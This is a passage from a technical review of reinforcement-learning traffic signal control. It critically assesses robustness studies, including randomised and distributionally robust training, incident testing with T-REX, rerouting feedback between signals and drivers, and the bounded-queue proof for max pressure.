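The abstract reports a reduction in waiting time of "over 10%". This matches the night-time result, where randomisation cut the average wait by 12%, making it 4% shorter than under max pressure. In the morning, randomisation made waiting 7% longer, although travel time fell by 8%. The morning figures are hard to interpret because the average wait under two of the controllers is longer than the average trip.

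The night-time test mainly changed the traffic volume, which the researchers had deliberately not varied in training. The improvement is consistent with their theory that randomisation stops agents from memorising green times, but it does not show how the agents would cope with unfamiliar turning movements.

### What the ablations credit

Huang and colleagues also ran ablations, replacing one part of their method at a time. When each agent had its own critic instead of the shared one, average travel time rose from 231 to 298 seconds in the morning and from 124 to 134 at night. When the green times changed in evenly spaced steps instead of exponential ones, the night-time average was 145 or 158 seconds, depending on the spacing. Training without randomisation added 19 seconds in the morning and 6 at night. In these tests, the shared critic and the exponential steps therefore reduced travel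 time more than the randomisation did.

The finer of the two evenly spaced sets of steps (0, ±2, ±4, ±6 and ±8 seconds) differs from the exponential set only in having ±6 in place of ±1. This change alone seems unlikely to lengthen the average trip by 34 seconds. Some of the gap may come from chance differences between training runs, which could also easily explain the 6-second benefit from randomisation.

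Huang and colleagues also describe their control as highly stable, but they did not measure switching stability. They plotted the main green at the busiest junction against the number of vehicles and found that it lengthened and shortened with demand while staying within its limits. This shows that the controller responds to traffic, but the program would keep the green within its limits in any case. The design is better evidence of stability, because the phase order never changes and no green can change by more than 8 seconds from one cycle to the next. They could also have reported the average change in green time per cycle, which is a simple measure.

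### Randomisation against other differences

Randomised training is common in robotics, where it is called domain randomisation. *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2023) explains that learning algorithms tend to exploit a simulator's errors, so a policy that performs very well in simulation can be useless outside it.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods for handling differences between training and test conditions on ten simulated road networks. They trained agents in one simulation and tested them in another that differed in a known way, such as having noisy detectors or different driving behaviour. Randomisation helped reliably when the test signals prohibited some phase changes. But with faulty detectors or changed driving behaviour, a method that helped on one network could do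 harm on another. Methods that estimated what had changed, such as the true number of vehicles behind a noisy reading, generally did better than methods that tried to make the policy insensitive to the change. Demand was the same in training and testing, so the results provide little evidence of how these methods handle unfamiliar traffic patterns.

### Average and worst-case objectives

Suppose there are K traffic patterns, and J_k(θ) is the expected return under pattern k of a policy with parameters θ. Training on all the patterns equally maximises the average:

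max over θ of (1/K) Σ J_k(θ)

Distributionally robust training maximises the return under the worst mixture of the patterns:

max over θ of [ min over w of Σ w_k J_k(θ) ]

The weights w_k are nonnegative and sum to 1. A weighted average is never lower than its lowest member, so the worst mixture is the single pattern with the lowest return. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make the problem manageable in Amazon warehouses, where agents assign sorting chutes to parcel destinations.

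For example, suppose a junction near a stadium has two traffic patterns and can be controlled by either of two policies. The table gives the average delay per vehicle in seconds.

| Policy | Ordinary evening | After a match | Average of the two | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 45 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 60 | 47.5 | 60 |

Average training yields policy A, and worst-case training yields policy B. If there is a match on only one evening in ten, the average delay is 25 seconds under A and 37.5 seconds under B. Worst-case training still yields B because its objective does not depend on how often each traffic pattern occurs.

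### How the estimator finds difficult traffic

Pei, Borger and colleagues at the University of Groningen and Bilkent University adapted the warehouse method to traffic signals. They tested it on a grid of nine junctions in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), then on larger networks in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026).

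Training has three stages. The signal agents first learn in the ordinary way. The researchers then freeze the agents and train a second program, the worst-case estimator, to find traffic that the agents handle poorly. Finally, the agents train again on the traffic that the estimator selects.

Every 10 simulated minutes, the estimator takes the average speed and traffic density at each junction over the previous 10 minutes and outputs a weight for each traffic pattern. The program multiplies each pattern's flows by its weight and adds the results. If a road carries 600 vehicles an hour in a pattern with a weight of 0.7 and 200 in a pattern with a weight of 0.3, it gets 480 an hour for the next 10 minutes.

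The signal agents control this traffic and store the results for their own training. The estimator's reward is the total waiting time of all vehicles over the 10 minutes. Its training maximises the average of

r × log μ(w | s)

where r is that waiting time and μ(w | s) is the probability of choosing weights w after observing s. Choices followed by more waiting therefore get a stronger push towards being repeated. The signal is noisy, because queues left over from the previous 10 minutes add to the waiting whatever the estimator chooses.

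In the 2025 experiments, the estimator stayed fixed during the last stage, so it kept selecting traffic that had been difficult for the original agents. In the 2026 experiments, it continued to learn and could follow the agents' weaknesses as they changed.

Blending takes a weighted average of the flows in different patterns, whereas the mixture in the objective amounts to picking one whole pattern at random. Suppose one pattern has 800 vehicles an hour going east and 200 going west, and another has the reverse. An equal blend has 500 each way. The two directions can share a green, so the blend needs less green time than either original pattern. To produce the hardest traffic, the estimator may have to put nearly all the weight on one pattern. It also cannot create a day busier than the busiest pattern it blends.

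### Results on three networks

Pei and colleagues used a nine-junction grid with the block lengths of central Athens and eight traffic patterns of 5,000 vehicles an hour each, one based on drone footage of Athens and seven invented. The original PPO agents had trained only on an even flow of 4,800 vehicles an hour. Retraining shortened the queues under all eight patterns, from an average of 74 vehicles across the network to 40. The longest average queue under any pattern fell from 105 vehicles to 51.

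The average queue fell from 66 vehicles to 38 on a ninth pattern, which was based on Sioux Falls and not used in training. This was not an especially difficult test, since the original agents had shorter queues on it than on six of the eight other patterns.

The 2026 experiments used a grid of 25 junctions and a model of central Monaco with 30. Each network had eleven traffic patterns for training, totalling roughly 3,000 vehicles an hour on the grid and 2,383 in Monaco. Pei and colleagues retrained agents that each used one of four learning methods: PPO, a simple linear form of Q-learning, and two actor-critic methods, IA2C and MA2C. MA2C agents also observe their neighbours' recent policies. The table gives the average number of vehicles queuing across the whole network.

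| Network and method | All patterns, before | All patterns, after | Worst pattern, before | Worst pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, IA2C | 115 | 109 | 220 | 180 |
| Grid, MA2C | 113 | 95 | 203 | 149 |
| Grid, linear Q-learning | 160 | 104 | 351 | 280 |
| Grid, PPO | 95 | 17 | 250 | 34 |
| Monaco, IA2C | 55 | 16 | 203 | 55 |
| Monaco, MA2C | 19 | 14 | 49 | 47 |
| Monaco, linear Q-learning | 124 | 26 | 315 | 81 |
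| Monaco, PPO | 64 | 16 | 215 | 55 |

All four methods also improved on one held-out traffic pattern in each network, adapted from Hangzhou traffic for the grid and taken from the public dataset's original demand for Monaco. Pei and colleagues say the reliability of this generalisation needs further study. Neither paper compares the agents with fixed-time, actuated or commercial adaptive control, so the results show only an improvement over other learned policies.

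### Did robustness cost nothing on average?

Pei and colleagues present the 2026 results as better worst-case performance with no loss on average. But the original PPO agents in Monaco were far from the best average policy, since retraining cut the queue from 64 vehicles to 16. Their reward was minus the queue, which is very close to the score in the table, and if they had already found the policy with the best average return, retraining could not have raised that average.

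More training could explain much of the gain. The original agents trained for a million steps, or about 760 episodes if each step is one 5-second decision, and retraining added 1,000 episodes. A fair comparison would train another set of agents for the same number of extra episodes with the patterns in their ordinary rotation, but Pei and colleagues leave extended baseline training to future work.

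The MA2C result in Monaco also suggests that the improvement came from extra training. Retraining shortened the average queue by 29% but the queue under the worst traffic pattern by only 3%, whereas a worst-case method is meant to help the worst pattern more than the average.

The nine-junction experiment has other confounding factors. The original agents had trained on one pattern, so retraining added variety as well as an emphasis on difficult traffic. Their training episodes also lasted only 15 minutes, so they had never trained on a queue that had been growing for longer than that. The retraining episodes lasted 160 minutes and the tests lasted an hour.

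Liu and colleagues compared random and worst-case selection of training patterns in a small simulated warehouse with nine patterns of parcel arrivals. When the program chose patterns at random, 1.56% of parcels failed to reach a chute and had to go round again, compared with 0.56% when it used the worst-case estimator. Policies trained and tested on a single pattern reached 0.53%, so training for robustness worsened performance very little there. This is good evidence that searching for the worst case can improve on variety alone, although the traffic papers have not shown that it does so at signals.

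Similar claims predate learned signal control. Yin (2008), in *Robust optimal traffic signal timing*, proposed timings that do better in the worst case "without losing much optimality". Zhang, Yin and Washburn (2009), in *Simulation-Based Robust Optimization for Signal Timing and Setting*, went further, reporting that robust fixed-time plans cut average delay by 18% to 26% on two simulated roads.

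However, the comparison plans were optimised only for average demand. Delay rises more and more steeply with demand, so the best plan for average demand is not generally the one with the lowest average delay across busy and quiet days. The robust plan could therefore do better on both measures. Luck in the search for good plans may also have affected the results, since on one of the roads, two searches for the best plan for average demand found plans with total delays of 307 and 277 vehicle-hours.

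### Handled badly or simply heavy?

An estimator that selects traffic to maximize waiting may select patterns in which long waits are unavoidable. An alternative measure is regret, which is how much longer the delay is than under the best possible policy for the same traffic. In the stadium example, suppose the best possible delays are 20 seconds on an ordinary evening and 58 after a match. Policy A's regret is then at most 12 seconds, while policy B's is 15 seconds on an ordinary evening, so A is the better choice by this measure. Worst-case training favored B because it ranked the policies by their full delay, including the 58 seconds that no policy could avoid after a match.

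*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows the same problem in a simple prediction task. One data set always has the value 0.1, and the other consists of coin flips worth 0 or 1. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both, and the penalty is the squared error. Worst-case training picks 0.6 because that lowers the larger penalty, the one on the coin flips, from 0.29 to 0.26. Most of that penalty is unavoidable, and picking 0.6 raises the penalty on the constant data from 0.04 to 0.25.

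Minimizing regret can also lead to a poor choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which it selects an option with losses of 0.5 on one data set and 0.9 on another over an option with losses of slightly over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. This happens because a third option, which has no loss on the first data set but does terribly on the second, sets an unrealistic standard for the first.

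The estimator in both traffic papers uses raw waiting time, which can be high because of either bad control or heavy traffic. Giving every pattern about the same total volume prevents the estimator from selecting a pattern just because it has the most vehicles. But two patterns with the same total can still differ in difficulty, for example if one concentrates its vehicles on a single street.

The results after retraining suggest how much of the queuing was avoidable. On the 25-junction grid, the worst pattern for the original PPO agents sent most vehicles from west to east and produced an average queue of 250 vehicles. After retraining, no pattern had an average queue longer than 34, so the original agents had handled that traffic badly. The same is true of the Athens pattern, where the queue fell from 105 vehicles to 33.

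One Monaco pattern, however, was the worst after retraining under three of the four methods, with queues of 47 to 55 vehicles. MA2C had started at 49 and hardly improved. This suggests that much of the remaining queue is unavoidable, or at least that these agents cannot remove it with the information they have. An estimator rewarded for raw waiting would keep selecting this pattern even if the agents had little left to learn from it.

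The worst pattern also depends on the measure. Under one pattern on the nine-junction grid, the original agents had the shortest average queue, at 60 vehicles, but also the lowest average speed, at 4.7 metres a second. Vehicles creeping forward or held outside the network could again explain the mismatch.

To reward the estimator for regret instead, researchers would need to know the best achievable waiting time for each pattern. This is normally unknown, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) discusses ways to approximate it. With eleven patterns, researchers could train a separate set of agents on each one and subtract those agents' waiting time from the estimator's reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents like these in the warehouse, but used them only for comparison.

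## Road incidents and drivers who change route

In the tests described so far, the volume or direction of traffic changed, but every road stayed open and drivers did not change route to avoid congestion. A crash reduces the number of vehicles a road can carry, and drivers who hear about it may take other roads, adding traffic to other junctions. Rodrigues and Azevedo, who simulated the surge after a concert, also simulated incidents at their single junction. With two colleagues, they later built T-REX, a program for testing signal controllers across a whole network while stopped vehicles block lanes and drivers respond. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* describes the program and uses it to test four learned controllers.

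### How T-REX blocks a road

T-REX runs on top of SUMO. For each incident, it randomly picks a road, a position along the road, a number of lanes to block, a start time and a duration. Every road is equally likely to be picked on an invented grid, but busy roads are more likely in models of real cities. The number of blocked lanes is equally likely to be anything from one to all of them, so a third of the incidents on a three-lane road close it completely. T-REX then blocks the lanes with stationary vehicles for the chosen duration.

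Incident durations follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.029, which gives an average of about 34 minutes if the rate is per minute. Each simulation lasts an hour, and an incident can start as late as 20 minutes before the end. On these figures, about a third of incidents outlast the simulation, so the tests cover the build-up of congestion better than the recovery.

Drivers slow down when they come within stopping distance of the blockage. T-REX calculates this distance in metres from a formula used in road design:

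distance = 0.278·V·t + 0.039·V²/a

where V is the speed in km/h, t a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a a braking rate of 3.4 m/s². A car travelling at 50 km/h starts to slow 63 metres away. It then passes the incident at 8 km/h, and drivers also become more willing to change lanes early. If each car occupies 7.5 metres and keeps a one-second gap, an open lane moving at 8 km/h carries about 820 vehicles an hour, less than half the usual saturation flow. An incident can therefore reduce capacity even in the lanes it does not block.

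### How drivers find out and decide

A driver in T-REX can learn of an incident from the radio, a roadside sign, a phone or the delay itself. The chance of becoming aware on a given road is

P = 1 − (1 − P_radio)(1 − P_sign)(1 − P_online)(1 − P_delay)

Radio bulletins come every five minutes and 70% of drivers listen. Each bulletin informs half the listeners who do not yet know about the incident, so 35% of all drivers know after one bulletin and 53% after two. Signs stand on 40% of roads and switch on ten minutes after the incident starts. A sign 200 metres from the incident informs half the drivers who pass it, and one 400 metres away informs a fifth. Online reports appear after five minutes and have reached 31% of drivers ten minutes later. Drivers delayed by more than two minutes may also infer that something is wrong.

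A driver who knows about the incident reroutes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−V)), where

V = 2.5 × (change of direction) + 2.5 × (saving) − 5

The first quantity ranges from 0, if the best next road is the usual one, to 1, if it is completely different. The second is the share of the remaining travel cost that the driver would save. The printed formula gives this saving a negative sign, presumably by mistake, because drivers would then be less willing to reroute the more they stood to save. If a different road would halve the remaining cost, V is −1.25 and the probability of rerouting is 22%. This probability can never exceed 50%, although a driver may face the choice again at the next junction.

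Rerouting in these tests may be quite limited. Read literally, the radio and online formulas count only news that reaches the driver during the trip, so someone who sets off 20 minutes after a crash on a two-and-a-half-minute trip would have only about a 10% chance of hearing of it from either source. The researchers also had no data on real drivers to help them set these values. They don't report how many drivers rerouted or how the controllers would have performed with fixed routes, so the effect of rerouting alone is unmeasured.

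### Controllers and measures

The four learned controllers differ mainly in how they coordinate junctions. IDQN trains a separate Q-network for each junction and rewards it for reducing accumulated delay. IPPO has the same structure but learns with PPO. MPLight trains one Q-network for all junctions and penalises pressure, the difference between the queues entering and leaving a junction. FMA2C is hierarchical. A manager agent for each region sets a desired direction of flow, which the agent at each junction takes into account when choosing phases.

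The researchers compared the four learned controllers with a fixed plan, random choices, max pressure and a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. None of these comparison controllers was actuated. IDQN and MPLight trained for 100 simulated hours and the other two for 1,400, each with five random seeds. The incident runs had two random incidents per hour.

Besides travel times and queues, the researchers calculated several measures of robustness:

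- The learning stability index is the average squared change in travel time from one episode to the next.
- Final performance deviation is the gap between the last episode and the best one, as a share of the best.
- The convergence rate is one divided by the number of episodes until performance settles, with a minus sign if the agent ends up worse than it began.
- The relative area difference adds up travel time over the whole of training and compares the totals with and without incidents.
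- The performance degradation index compares the travel time of a frozen policy in a test with its travel time in training.

The relative area difference can make poor training look excellent. On one Cologne network, IPPO's was −40%, but only because its training without incidents had gone even worse. The stability index is affected by random incidents as well as by learning. For IDQN on the grid, it rose from 7 without incidents to 815 with them, which means that the typical change between episodes grew from about 3 seconds to 29. But max pressure, which does not learn, had a standard deviation of 20 seconds across incident tests on the same grid, and two tests with that spread typically differ by 28 seconds. If the researchers calculated the index for single runs, random incidents alone could account for nearly all of the rise.

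### Travel times under incidents

The table gives average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them. The figures for the learned controllers come from the best stretch of training, so they somewhat overstate how well those controllers perform. Three rows for the Ingolstadt corridor (max pressure, greedy and IDQN) are mislabelled in the original, and the order here follows the paper's discussion of the results.

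| Controller | Grid (16 signals) | Cologne corridor (3) | Cologne region (8) | Ingolstadt corridor (7) | Ingolstadt region (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 205 / 214 | 76 / 117 | 115 / 129 | 117 / 176 | 295 / 309 |
| Max pressure | 160 / 182 | 129 / 190 | 92 / 108 | 80 / 111 | 551 / 551 |
| Greedy | 145 / 161 | 135 / 158 | 85 / 93 | 101 / 120 | 302 / 334 |
| IDQN | 146 / 192 | 92 / 150 | 86 / 102 | 72 / 103 | 243 / 263 |
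| MPLight | 160 / 187 | 111 / 179 | 99 / 107 | 79 / 126 | 285 / 307 |
| IPPO | 224 / 271 | 115 / 190 | 111 / 178 | 104 / 133 | 310 / 337 |
| FMA2C | 216 / 234 | 88 / 127 | 98 / 109 | 87 / 114 | 253 / 282 |

With incidents, a simple rule or a fixed plan beat every learned controller on three of the five networks. On the Cologne corridor, FMA2C was the best learned controller, but the fixed plan was faster both with and without incidents. IDQN was the fastest controller on both Ingolstadt networks.

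The researchers conclude that independent and pressure-based agents learn quickly but degrade sharply under incidents. The grid results fit this conclusion well. Without incidents, IDQN and MPLight settled after 70 to 80 episodes, compared with about 500 for FMA2C. Incidents then lengthened travel times by 32% under IDQN and by 9% under FMA2C. Trips still took longer under FMA2C than under IDQN, however, because they were already much longer without incidents.

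Their other conclusion, that hierarchical coordination is more robust on large, irregular networks, has less support. In the Ingolstadt region, incidents lengthened trips by 12% under the hierarchical method, FMA2C, and by 8% under IDQN. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from an experiment in which agents first trained without incidents and then kept learning after incidents began. In Ingolstadt, FMA2C improved to 303 seconds, while IDQN's performance fluctuated heavily and MPLight had not stabilized even before the incidents began. On the grid, IDQN rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 when incidents began, then gradually recovered. FMA2C and MPLight were less affected at first but got worse as training continued.

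In a separate test in the Ingolstadt region, an IDQN policy trained without incidents and then frozen averaged 285 seconds when incidents occurred, lower than FMA2C's 303 seconds. Hierarchy may make continued learning steadier on a large network, but these experiments do not show that it shortens drivers' trips.

### Does practice with incidents help?

In that separate test, the researchers trained one set of policies with incidents and another without, then ran both on simulations with incidents. They left out IPPO because it had overfitted in training. Each cell gives two average travel times in seconds, the first for policies trained without incidents and the second for policies trained with them.

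| Network | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 235 / 239 | 192 / 179 | 269 / 252 |
| Cologne corridor | 215 / 260 | 218 / 248 | 248 / 198 |
| Cologne region | 153 / 146 | 129 / 224 | 292 / 224 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 185 / 174 | 153 / 174 | 189 / 209 |
| Ingolstadt region | 285 / 453 | 515 / 556 | 366 / 334 |

Training with incidents shortened trips in seven of the fifteen comparisons, about what chance would produce. It could also harm performance in ordinary traffic. On the grid without incidents, IDQN averaged 152 seconds after normal training and 254 after training with incidents. The researchers conclude that exposure to incidents does not help unless the agent has explicit information that one is happening. The claim that this information would make a difference is a guess, because none of their agents received it.

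It also fits poorly with their earlier work. Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated an incident that blocked 50 metres of the left-hand lanes on the eastern approach to their junction for two hours. With an agent trained only on ordinary mornings, travel times nearly tripled in the worst cases. With an agent trained with the incident, they averaged 250 seconds, compared with 322 under actuated control and 395 under a fixed plan. This agent observed queues and the time since each phase last had a green, and it had no direct information about the incident either.

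A simpler explanation is repetition. The single-junction agent trained on the same blockage, on the same approach and at the same time, in every episode, and the researchers tested it on that blockage. In T-REX, the incidents occur in different places. The grid has about 80 one-way road sections, so with two incidents per episode, 100 training episodes block each section only two or three times on average. FMA2C trained for 1,400 episodes, or about 35 blockages per section, and benefited most consistently, on four of the five networks. Training IDQN for as long would show whether the amount of practice makes the difference.

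*A Resilient Intelligent Traffic Signal Control Scheme for Accident Scenario at Intersections* (2023) gives a little more evidence that agents can learn despite accidents at junctions. According to the T-REX researchers' review, the paper reports that learning stayed stable when vehicles stopped at varying distances from the signal.

### What a controller gains from being told

The T-REX team has since tested the value of incident information directly, but with a different kind of controller. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to predict how queues would respond to a proposed sequence of phases. Every 10 seconds, the program searches for the sequences with the shortest predicted queues and waiting times over the next 20 to 60 seconds. It revises one junction's sequence at a time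 and accepts a revision only if it improves the prediction for the whole network. It applies the first phase of each sequence, then starts again with new measurements.

This controller had the shortest average travel time in every incident scenario on the grid and in the Ingolstadt region, ahead of max pressure, a fixed plan and five learned controllers, including the four from T-REX. Unlike the others, it immediately received the location of each incident and the number of lanes blocked. When the researchers withheld this information, average travel time rose by only 2.1 seconds on the grid and did not measurably change in Ingolstadt. Queue data apparently contain most of the information this controller needs. This counts against the idea that controllers handle incidents poorly because they lack information about them, although that information might be more useful to a policy that never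 predicts traffic.

Detector coverage mattered more. Many approaches in Ingolstadt widen into separate lanes just before the signal, with a median length of 24 metres, enough for about three cars. The learned controllers could observe only these lanes, but most of the queue stood upstream, where a queue-based reward does not count it.

Even when Nguyen and colleagues gave max pressure the same upstream counts, their controller had 13% shorter travel times. When they kept the same measurements and search but replaced the learned predictions with a conventional traffic model, travel time rose by 31% to 34%. Both the extra measurements and the predictions therefore helped. Their travel times also include vehicles that could not enter the network, whose omission distorts many earlier comparisons. But the program imposed no minimum green beyond its 10-second decision interval, so the controller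 would have less freedom at a real signal.

### A signal that attracts its own traffic

Drivers also change route when no road is blocked. If a signal gives one road more green time, trips along it become quicker and more drivers choose it. The controller then measures heavier traffic and may give the road even more green time.

Suppose 1,800 vehicles an hour travel from a suburb to a city centre by one of two roads, which meet at a signal just before the centre. North Road has one lane and South Road has two. Apart from the signal, North Road is 10 seconds quicker. The cycle is 90 seconds, with 80 seconds of usable green, and each lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour. The controller divides the green in proportion to the number of vehicles per lane, a standard rule that gives both roads the same volume-to-capacity ratio. The delay formula used earlier for a fixed-time signal then gives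 these results, in seconds per vehicle:

| Vehicles per hour, North / South | Green, North / South (s) | Volume-to-capacity ratio | Delay, North | Delay, South | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 1,200 | 40 / 40 | 0.75 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| 900 / 900 | 53 / 27 | 0.84 | 23 | 38 | 30 |
| 1,200 / 600 | 64 / 16 | 0.94 | 25 | 60 | 37 |
| 1,400 / 400 | 70 / 10 | 1.00 | 34 | 85 | 45 |

In the first row, North Road has 3 seconds more delay but is still 7 seconds quicker overall, so some drivers switch to it. The controller then gives North Road more green time, and North Road's advantage grows to 25 seconds in the second row and 61 seconds by the last. Every driver who switches saves time and every retiming follows a sensible rule, but average delay has risen by 80% and the junction is saturated because traffic has moved from a road with two lanes to a road with one.

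A fixed plan with 40 seconds of green for each road would have stopped the shift to North Road early. As drivers moved there, its queue would have grown until the road lost its advantage, at about 675 vehicles an hour. Average delay would then have been about 27 seconds. Transport researchers call this a user equilibrium, a state in which no driver can save time by switching routes. Bazzan (2022) explains in *Improving Urban Mobility* that such an equilibrium does not generally minimise drivers' total travel time.

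The feedback would help if South Road were the quicker one, because the same rule would then draw drivers to the road with more lanes and the volume-to-capacity ratio would fall. But a controller that uses only current traffic data cannot distinguish this case from the harmful one. A learning agent has the same difficulty if drivers in its simulator never change route. Even if the simulated drivers changed route from one day to the next, a discount factor of 0.99 per five seconds would give tomorrow's traffic almost no weight in today's decision.

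### From Allsop to drivers that learn

*Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to a 1974 paper by Richard Allsop. Earlier methods took the flow on each road as given and optimised the signals for it. Allsop instead treated the flows as functions of the signal settings, because drivers respond to travel costs, which the settings change. *The re-distributional Effects of an area Traffic Control Policy* (Maher and Akçelik, 1975) showed that continually re-optimising signal plans can gradually make a network perform worse, as happens in the two-road example.

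One early remedy was to retime the signals for the current flows, work out which routes drivers would take with the new timings, and repeat until neither the timings nor the routes changed. Peng and colleagues note that this process may never settle, and that when it does the result may be far from the best available. Another remedy was to influence the routes directly, for example by banning turns. In *Route Control-Simulation Experiments*, controlling routes cut total journey time by between 0 and 25% in simulations of three networks with five patterns of origins and destinations. The range is wide because the benefit depends on how far drivers' own choices are from the best distribution of traffic.

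Reinforcement learning allows signals and drivers to adapt at the same time. Bazzan credits Marco Wiering with a version from 2000 in which both learned, but the signals had to know each driver's destination. Bazzan's own group later simulated a grid with 32 signals, where the drivers learned from the outcome of each trip and the signals learned continuously. Each driver learns to shorten its own trip, while each signal learns to shorten its local queues. Each also makes the other's environment non-stationary, so some guarantees of convergence no longer hold. Travel times and queues still fell in the experiments.

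Peng and colleagues went further and let agents choose the routes. Signal agents pick phases, and wherever the routes between an origin and a destination divide, a routing agent directs vehicles onto one of them. The agents share observations and rewards, so a routing agent can learn to keep traffic away from a signal that is about to become congested. On a modified version of the Sioux Falls network, a common test case, controlling both signals and routes outperformed controlling either alone. This design relies on drivers following instructions, and the researchers also tested it with lower compliance.

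Drivers can also cause congestion by following route advice. Bazzan describes simulations in which every driver received the same recommendation, and so many followed it that the recommended road became congested. Giving drivers different advice, or advice that covers only local conditions, reduces this problem.

Most research on learned signals leaves these effects out, although nobody seems to have counted how many evaluations keep routes fixed. Bazzan wrote in 2022 that few studies use reinforcement learning for signals and route choice at the same time, and T-REX found that studies of incidents generally do not include rerouting. An improvement measured with fixed routes may shrink or grow once drivers adjust to the new signals.

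### Training signals for recovery

After a long closure, drivers may take many trips to settle on new routes, and signal timing affects which routes they settle on. *Resilience Analysis of Urban Road Networks Based on Adaptive Signal Controls* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines learned signals with a model of drivers who revise their choices from day to day. *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach and includes recovery in the reward.

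The relative area index used in the study adds up the gap between the network's normal performance and its performance after a disruption, until traffic settles. A small, long-lasting loss can therefore score as badly as a large, brief one. Q-learning agents observe the flow and capacity of each road and adjust how they divide green time. A traffic model moves queues through the network within each simulated day. Between days, drivers change their routes and departure times based on what they experienced.

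*AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (HEP Journals, 2026), a press release about the study, reports tests on the Sioux Falls network in which the researchers cut the capacity of selected roads by 25%, 50% or 75% and compared the agents with three conventional methods. One was the rule from the two-road example, which equalises volume-to-capacity ratios. In a severe disruption at three-armed junctions, traffic settled after 38 rounds of driver adjustment under the agents, compared with 49 under the equalising rule, and the index was 50% lower. At five-armed junctions the index was 24% lower. In a severe disruption at six-armed junctions on the larger Anaheim network, it was 45% lower.

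The new reward explains only part of the benefit. In the severe five-armed case, agents with the recovery reward had an index of 4.71, while agents that minimised total travel cost had 5.55. The equalising rule's score works out at about 6.18, so ordinary cost-based learning achieved over 40% of the improvement over that rule. A reward for settling quickly did worst of the three learned rewards, at 5.73, because a network can settle quickly into a congested pattern.

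These figures do not show how many days of disruption a city would save, because a round of adjustment is not a calendar day. The comparison also leaves out actuated control, max pressure and other learned controllers. Xiang and colleagues gave their agents the capacity of each road, which in effect reveals where the damage is. A city would have to estimate that capacity after a flood or crash. Hiding it from the agents in an otherwise identical experiment would show how much their performance depends on knowing it.

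## Max pressure: a rule with a proof of bounded queues

Max pressure is a fixed rule that is guaranteed to keep queues bounded under idealised conditions. None of the learned controllers described so far has such a guarantee. Max pressure needs no training or demand forecast, so researchers often compare learned controllers against it.

Max pressure comes from radio networks. In 1992, Tassiulas and Ephremides proposed that each station should favour the link on which its own backlog most exceeds the next station's. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2012) and Varaiya (2013) independently adapted this rule to traffic signals, according to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

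### Choosing a phase

The pressure of a movement is the queue waiting to make it minus the average queue on the road it feeds. If x(l, m) is the number of vehicles on road l waiting to enter road m, the pressure is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) · x(m, p)

where r(m, p) is the share of vehicles on road m that continue to road p. The second term is zero if road m leads out of the network. The controller multiplies each movement's pressure by its saturation flow, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

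Suppose a controller decides every 10 seconds, and each movement can discharge 5 vehicles in that time. On the road to the east, 80% of vehicles go straight and join a queue of 10, while 20% turn and join a queue of 5. The average queue, weighted by these shares, is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

| Movement | Vehicles waiting | Average queue beyond | Pressure | Saturation flow × pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
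| Eastbound | 12 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Westbound | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Northbound | 8 | 1 | 7 | 35 |
| Southbound | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

The north–south phase scores 55 and the east–west phase 45, so north–south gets the green even though more vehicles are waiting east–west (18, compared with 13 north–south). A longest-queue rule would have released the eastbound vehicles, most of which would have joined another queue one block later. The calculation uses only the queues around one junction, so it needs no central computer.

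### Why the queues stay bounded

From one decision to the next, each queue changes by a simple sum:

new queue = old queue − vehicles served + vehicles arriving

No vehicles are served on red. On green, the number served is the smaller of the saturation flow and the queue. Arrivals come from outside the network or from the junction upstream.

Varaiya's proof measures congestion with a Lyapunov function, V, which is the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths. If V tends to fall whenever it is large, the queues cannot grow without limit.

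When one vehicle leaves a queue of x and joins a queue of y, V changes by −2(x − y) + 2. For example, moving a vehicle from a queue of 12 to a queue of 9 changes V from 144 + 81 = 225 to 121 + 100 = 221. Apart from the constant 2, each vehicle served reduces V by twice the pressure of its movement. Max pressure selects the phase with the highest saturation flow times pressure, which gives the largest expected reduction in V.

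New arrivals push V up again. Whether service can outpace them depends on demand, which must lie strictly inside the network's capacity. This means that some fixed division of green time would let every movement discharge more vehicles than arrive for it. Under that fixed plan, V would fall on average whenever queues were long. Max pressure does at least as well as the plan at every step, up to a constant, and the controller does not have to know either the plan or the demand. The result is

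expected change in V ≤ k − ε × (total queue)

where k is a constant and ε is a positive number that depends on the spare capacity. Once the total queue exceeds k/ε, V falls on average. If we add this inequality up over T steps, the intermediate values of V cancel. Since V is never negative, we get

average total queue ≤ k/ε + V(start)/(εT)

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the long-run average queue is at most k/ε. No controller can keep queues bounded if demand exceeds capacity, so in this sense max pressure handles as much traffic as any controller can.

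Bounded queues can still be long. As demand approaches capacity, ε shrinks and the limit k/ε grows. If k is 200, the limit is 100 vehicles when ε is 2 and 2,000 when ε is 0.1. The theorem also does not show that max pressure minimises delay, so another controller might achieve less.

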